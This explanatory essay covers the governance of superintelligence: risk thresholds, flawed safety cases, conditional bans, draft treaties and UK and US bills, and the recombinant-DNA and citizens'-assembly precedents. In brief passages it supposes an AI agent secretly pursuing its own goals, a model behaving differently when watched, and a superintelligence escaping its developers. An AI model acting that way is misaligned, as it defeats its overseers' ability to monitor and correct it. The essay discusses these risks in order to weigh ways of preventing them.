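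The American method would limit the extinction risk from AI to 0.1 percent of humanity's other extinction risks. If those other risks total 0.1 percent a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier, the limit is 1 in a million a year. Someone who thought the other risks were ten times higher would allow AI to be ten times more dangerous, which seems perverse.

Regulators disagree about acceptable risk even for much smaller disasters. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from one another. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own analysis of costs and benefits, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Such an analysis would bring back the disputes about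 future generations and the value of longer lives that a fixed limit seemed to avoid.

Like others, Price answers the comparison with Pascal's wager by noting that many experts do not think the risk from AI is tiny. He also compares choosing a limit to how institutions decide which errors to tolerate. An emergency room admits many healthy people to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. On this view, someone who says AI poses no existential risk needs much stronger evidence than someone who says it might.

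### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a developer submits a safety case that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. That is the chance if the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to include the possibility that it is not. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

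(0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001

The true risk is therefore about 1 in 10,000, or a hundred times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

| Risk claimed in the safety case | Chance that the case is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
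| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500,000 |

The second row shows why a claim of extremely low risk may be worthless. A physicist once gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues in response that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimated probability.

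A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical research which suggests that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted, and many other flawed papers would remain. An earlier accelerator, on Long Island, began operating partly on the basis of a study that put one danger below 2 in a billion a year. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3 percent. The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would have been alive to observe it. The accelerator ran for five years before anyone corrected this, and the corrected estimate was still very low.

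Errors can exaggerate a risk as well as understate it, but if the claimed risk is one in a million, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. One objection is that nobody can prove an argument flawless, so this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that a falling pencil has no plausible way to end the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. By contrast, researchers have described a plausible way a superintelligence could end the world, though they disagree about how likely it is.

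"Probing the Improbable" recommends supporting a conclusion that something is safe with several independent arguments. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any black hole would evaporate. If one did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and similar black holes created by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If both arguments failed, the survival of old, dense stars showed that a black hole could not consume the Earth quickly.

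Suppose there are two independent arguments that the risk from AI is negligible, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 when both are flawed, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million, which just meets Price's limit. But if there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that both rely on the same false assumption, the risk rises to about 1 in 100,000. Both might assume, for example, that the model behaves the same way whether or not people are watching it.

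The formula also shows that a burden of proof cannot replace judgement about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say the chance of catastrophe was low even if a developer's safety case were flawed, because they expect defences outside the AI to hold. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone would say the chance was high. The two sides could find the same weaknesses in the safety case and still disagree about whether it met the limit.

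### Checking whether anyone understands the argument

A safety case is less reassuring if the person who approves it does not understand it. In the past, people usually had to understand a system to write a good safety case for it, but an AI can now produce a plausible one that nobody has thought through. In its draft, ONR asks operators to tell readers when AI has substantially influenced a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes assessing the decision-maker's understanding before the decision.

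Their method requires two documents. The first explains why the available understanding is good enough. It covers whether the argument rests on evidence, whether its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision, and whether it conflicts with outside knowledge. In the second, the decision-maker must show that she can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if circumstances changed, challenge it and revise it. She must also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters.

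Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI agent to write software for its robots, even though the agent might secretly be pursuing its own goals. Answering the method's questions led them to change both the system and its safety case, which suggests that the method can find weaknesses. They also applied it to the argument that anyone who builds a superintelligence will kill everyone. They wrote tests for the decision-maker in the robotics example, but nobody has taken them, so there is no evidence yet that the tests can tell real understanding from good preparation.

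The proposed test would probably catch an executive who approved a system on the basis of a summary, but it is less likely to catch an error shared by a whole field. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the theory behind their bomb and might well have passed such a test before the explosion. The test could still be valuable when applied to a superintelligence if it showed that nobody understood the system well enough to approve it. With the burden of proof on the developer, that would be a reason to refuse permission.

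### Who sets the limit and who checks it

AI companies now mostly choose their own thresholds, run many of the tests and decide what to do about the results. Koessler and colleagues encourage them to experiment with risk thresholds but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. HSE held that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about whether it is tolerable, using the best available technical advice. Its own limits had some public basis. It derived the limit for accidents that kill 50 people from the risks of a group of industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

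No single parliament could represent everyone a superintelligence would put at risk. Governments could agree on a common limit, but a country that expected large benefits might want a looser limit than one that expected small benefits.

Someone must also check the developer's figures, which takes access, expertise and independence. Companies know more about what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences, so neither can estimate every risk alone. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own estimates, because companies benefit from low ones. Those regulators would need enough specialists to find flaws that the developer's staff had missed.

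They would also need the power to say no. The Challenger engineers had the expertise and gave the right advice, but their company wanted to please its customer and overruled them. A British nuclear operator cannot overrule ONR, because it needs ONR's licence to operate. If AI developers needed a similar licence to train a superintelligence, the requirement would work as a ban until one of them could write a convincing safety case.

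## Prohibiting development until conditions are met

Requiring a licence that no developer could yet obtain would in effect ban building a superintelligence. Some campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it explicitly instead. A conditional prohibition is a ban that lasts until stated conditions are met, such as proof of safety or public approval.

Governments already regulate new medicines this way. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. The company has to persuade the agency, and if the evidence is missing or the experts disagree, the drug stays off the market.

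A conditional prohibition also splits the decision between legislators, who choose the conditions, and a named body, which decides whether they have been met. The legislators still have to put a price on extinction and decide how much unborn people matter, at least implicitly, but the body does not. Someone who cares mostly about later generations would want a very demanding safety standard, while someone with an incurable disease would want a looser one.

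Drug regulators can rely on companies testing a new drug on a few volunteers first, which limits any harm to those volunteers. AI regulators would have no equivalent small trial for a superintelligence that could escape from its developers.

### Scientific consensus and public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures. It does not specify who would judge whether the two conditions are met or how they would be measured. This probably helped it attract so many signatories, but a law would have to be more specific.

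For the first condition, governments could appoint an international panel like the one that assesses climate science. The *International AI Safety Report* already brings together experts to survey the evidence, although it does not certify anything as safe. The panel would need a definition of "broad". If 90 percent of its members had to agree, a representative panel could never lift the ban if 15 percent of qualified researchers would never accept any proof. If a simple majority were enough, the panel could lift the ban while nearly half the experts still expected a catastrophe. Whoever appointed the members would also have great influence over the result, since AI companies employ many of the leading experts.

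Another difficulty is that the Statement requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be developed safely. Scientists might agree that it *can* be safe if its developers follow a certain method, but safe development also depends on whether a particular company follows that method when it is in a hurry. Inspectors and former employees might judge that better than computer scientists.

Public support is easier to measure, but someone has to decide whose support counts and how long it must last. Opinion could swing after an accident or a medical breakthrough. Since a launch might be irreversible, it would be reasonable to require approval in two votes held at least a year apart.

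The Statement requires both conditions, so the ban stays in place if scientists think a system is dangerous or the public rejects it. Requiring public approval as well does not necessarily make a dangerous launch much less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists would wrongly clear a dangerous system 10 percent of the time. If voters then approved half of the cleared systems, regardless of their safety, the chance of launching the dangerous one would fall to 5 percent. If voters always followed the scientists, it would stay at 10 percent. The better argument for requiring public approval is that people are entitled to refuse a risk even when experts have judged it correctly. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without broad public consent.

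### A draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, describe what a worldwide ban might involve. Their draft agreement would restrict both the computation used to train AI and the research that makes training more efficient.

Member countries would forbid any new training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could do smaller ones freely. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit for new runs.

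Governments could enforce the limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then monitor their use. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

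Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would take four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for training a large new model. But it would reach 10^22 operations in about 15 days and 10^23 in about five months, so the rules would be much easier to break by secretly improving an existing model.

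Limits on chips would also become less effective as AI methods improved. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep AI's abilities at the same level, regulators would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, and eventually monitor home computers. The researchers consider that unacceptable, so they would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

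The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful countries might join later. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical staff. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits for 30 days without asking the council.

The researchers leave the details of ending the ban open to debate. They suggest that the field should first have a years-long record of solving problems in making AI follow human intentions, and that experts should agree the methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The researchers do not suggest requiring public approval, so this ban could end without meeting the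 Statement's second condition. If lifting it required the council's consensus, either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely.

The researchers concede that their plan would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Verification might expose secrets, governments might abuse their new powers, and the halt could last for decades. They also admit that the agreement could fail. If leaders suspected that somebody was secretly building a superintelligence, they might have to choose between trusting the ban and abandoning it to build one themselves.

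They thought the plan would be sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They wrote that if existing systems can do much of the work of developing better ones, governments would have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. This warning already seems relevant, because in November 2026 Anthropic was deciding how long to wait before letting a new model help improve its successors.

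### Bills in London and Washington

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would start with national bans. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one written by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel presents the bill as a way to make the government confront the threat, and wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

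ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in places from the version Sobel introduced, defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can overcome or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who developed one intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

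The draft would also forbid people to work on automating AI research, and would count deliberately trying to make a model much better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or designing weapons as helping to develop superintelligence. A company could therefore commit the offence long before anyone built a superintelligence.

Defendants could not argue that they intended their work to produce benefits "of any kind". This would exclude cost-benefit reasoning from the trial, but not from the writing of the detailed rules by ministers. Those rules would have to be proportionate to the risk, and the minister would have to explain to Parliament every six months why the precautions were adequate and no stricter than necessary.

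In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

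That summary, from early September, applies the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably do that, so Congress could be banning products already on sale. The press release for the introduction, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, which may not exist yet. In both versions, the ban also covers any system capable of disempowering humanity.

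The pause is easier to define because it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This threshold is ten times the limit in the draft agreement and would have allowed DeepSeek-R1. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would later have to submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before releasing a system to the public.

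The proposals differ most in how their restrictions would end.

| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Draft international agreement | Years of successful safety research, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse (all suggestions) | The United States and China |
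| British draft bill | No condition stated | Parliament, by passing another act |
| US bill, ban on superintelligence | No condition stated | Congress, by passing another act |
| US bill, pause on other advanced AI | Safety rules and a review process are in place | A new federal department |

Both bills would ban superintelligence until a legislature chose to lift the ban, and neither sets conditions for doing so. That leaves the decision with elected representatives, but a future majority could lift the ban without any finding that superintelligence was safe. The American pause does have a condition, but officials could meet it by writing rules, whether or not the rules worked.

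Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the American bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress and was still in committee in November. Landes reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump, who told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", could veto it. Sanders repeated his demand for a ban on the Senate floor on 2 December.

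### Slowing down instead of stopping

Most AI executives who want more caution propose controlling the pace of development. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for placing external evaluators in AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that he went further on 30 November, proposing a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones.

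Six weeks is a short delay by the standards of the timing models discussed earlier. If safety work reduces a 50 percent risk by a tenth each year, an extra six weeks would reduce it to 49.4 percent. A brief delay could still be useful if researchers used it to examine a finished model for a particular fault.

A slower pace helps only if it leaves enough time for safety research. If developers are two years from a superintelligence and safety researchers need three, halving the speed of development gives the researchers four years, which is enough. If they need five, the superintelligence arrives a year too early, whereas a conditional prohibition would delay it until they finished. But pacing doesn't require anyone to define superintelligence or agree never to build it, so companies and governments may accept it sooner than a prohibition.

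On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, which comes close to a conditional prohibition. They also wanted shared standards, so that careful companies would not fall behind. The proposal would amount to a series of conditional bans if an independent regulator judged the safeguards and could refuse permission, but it would resemble companies' existing frameworks if each company judged its own.

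Governments have so far agreed to less than this. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A few days earlier the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither step limits what anyone may build. The dialogue could still matter to supporters of a ban, since the draft agreement would start with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions later.

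A company that slows down voluntarily cannot expect its competitors to wait. The day after Amodei and OpenAI published their proposals, Jeff Bezos announced a large Amazon model with downloadable weights.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists around the world once voluntarily paused promising research at the request of their peers. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from viruses linked to cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to postpone those two kinds of experiment until they had assessed the hazards. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

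In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

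The episode shows that a temporary ban need not become permanent, and that researchers can respect one without policing or satellite monitoring. But the circumstances were much easier than they are for AI. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public funding, and no company was about to earn billions from the results. The pause covered particular experiments for about seven months, while the draft agreement would halt a whole field for perhaps decades.

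The way the pause ended is an even weaker precedent. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on how to contain recombinant DNA while they learned more, though they had no consensus that it was safe. They had good reason to think that weakened bacteria would stay weak, but researchers dispute whether containment would work for a superintelligence.

Asilomar also left out the public, who would have shared the risks. Cambridge, Massachusetts, raised this complaint in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The city council imposed its own moratorium and appointed a review board of local residents, including a structural engineer and a nun who worked as a hospital nurse. After months of testimony from scientists on both sides, the board recommended allowing the research with safeguards stricter than the federal ones, and the council agreed. The residents were able to follow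 a technical dispute and did not ban the research out of fear.

### Obtaining a public decision

The Cambridge board resembled later citizens' assemblies, in which organisers choose members of the public by lottery, balance them by age, sex and other characteristics, and give them time to question experts before they vote. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution. Its work helped to frame the choice that the government put to voters in a 2018 referendum, and 66 percent approved the change.

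Organisers have tried similar methods on AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss online how chatbots should behave. Participants broadly accepted that a chatbot could use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, provided the person knew. In 2024 Belgium assembled 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to advise on how the European Union should handle AI. These exercises suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but neither was a vote on whether to build a superintelligence, and neither was binding on its organisers.

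In a January 2026 debate on an international moratorium, the British peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath recommended another model, the approach of the philosopher Mary Warnock. Clement-Jones (2026) recalled this with approval in *Superintelligent AI*. Warnock chaired a committee on fertility treatment and embryo research, which proposed in 1984 that scientists should need a licence to experiment on embryos and should never keep one alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted both rules in 1990. People who disagreed about the moral status of embryos could accept a clear limit and a regulator to enforce it. But nobody has found a limit for AI that is as clear and easy to measure as 14 days.

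A government that wanted to certify "strong public buy-in" could combine these procedures. After a scientific panel reported, an assembly could examine the report and write the ballot question, including the option of waiting. A referendum would follow, and launching would require a large majority. An assembly should not give consent on its own, partly because it is too small. If the public were evenly divided, a random group of 100 people would still contain at least 60 supporters about 3 percent of the time. After weeks of studying the question, the assembly's members could also reach a conclusion that most people who hadn't studied it would reject.

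No existing procedure can produce a fair worldwide vote. In the United Nations General Assembly each country has one vote, so the smallest two-thirds of the members, with about 8 percent of the world's population, could outvote the rest. If votes were allocated by population, India and China alone would have more than a third of them. In 2021 a group of organisations created a Global Assembly on climate change, with 100 members chosen by a lottery weighted by population. It had no power, but a similar body could show what people outside the leading AI countries thought after studying the question. Countries could also require a majority both of voters worldwide and of participating states, but that would not help people whose governments do not let them vote freely.

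### Objections and replies

The most common objection to a ban is that rivals would ignore it. The draft agreement's estimates support this objection when only one country stops. If the United States stopped, the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Casar acknowledges that this is why people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

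Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, replies that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so every government should in principle be able to support a prohibition. Whether this is right depends on how likely governments think a loss of control is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that builds it and that losing control of one means a loss of 1,000 for every country. When its rivals hold back, a government expects to gain from building only if it thinks the chance of losing control is below about 9 percent. A government that thinks the chance is 30 percent should want a ban that it can verify, but one that thinks it is 1 percent has a reason to cheat.

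If a rival is certain to build superintelligence anyway, holding back no longer protects anyone, and even a government that fears the technology may prefer to compete. Inspections can change that decision by showing that rivals have stopped. Other countries would need sanctions or persuasive evidence of the danger to restrain a government that does not fear superintelligence. The draft agreement would let members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a dangerous project, which could start a war if the project belonged to a nuclear-armed country.

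Governments could also abuse the powers needed to enforce a ban. Under ControlAI's draft, a minister could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months even if the company had broken no rule, and could renew the order repeatedly. The minister would have to consider less restrictive measures and give Parliament written reasons for each renewal, but Parliament would not have to vote. The draft agreement would involve tracking chips worldwide and questioning researchers about their work.

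The researchers behind the agreement answer that superintelligence could also produce a dictatorship. They estimate that if a company built one that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reason to accept some new powers, but it does not show that these particular powers are safe. Legislators could reduce the danger by making emergency orders lapse unless Parliament voted to renew them, and by letting inspectors use what they learned only to enforce the ban, as ControlAI's draft already does.

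A ban might also outlast its reasons. The agency enforcing it would have an interest in keeping it, and researchers who could have shown that superintelligence was safe might have moved to other fields. Supporters reply that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken launch, which is true as long as somebody has a duty to reconsider the ban. The ban could expire after, say, ten years unless legislators renewed it, but then a deadlocked legislature would legalise superintelligence by doing nothing. It would be safer to keep the ban in force and require the scientific panel to report every two years on which conditions remained unmet and what evidence would satisfy them. The British and American bills contain no such test, so their sponsors are less able to answer this objection than the Statement's signatories are.

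Finally, some people will die during a ban whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. At the present rate, about 620 million people die every ten years. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day of its launch, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year ban would result in about 310 million avoidable deaths. A launch with a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people would result in 800 million expected deaths. If every life counts equally, a ban that lowered this risk by about four percentage points would prevent more deaths than it caused.

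Supporters of a ban can add that it would not stop all medical progress. The draft agreement would let people keep using present AI systems and develop specialised ones, and Casar says his bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs. These exceptions would reduce the losses from waiting, but the losses would still grow with every year of the ban. On the same assumptions, a 30-year ban would have to lower the risk by almost 12 percentage points to make up for them, which is impossible if the risk is only 10 percent to begin with. Someone who accepts the 10 percent estimate and still wants to wait for decades must therefore expect much smaller benefits from superintelligence, give weight to later generations, or hold that people may refuse such a gamble even when taking it would mean fewer expected deaths.
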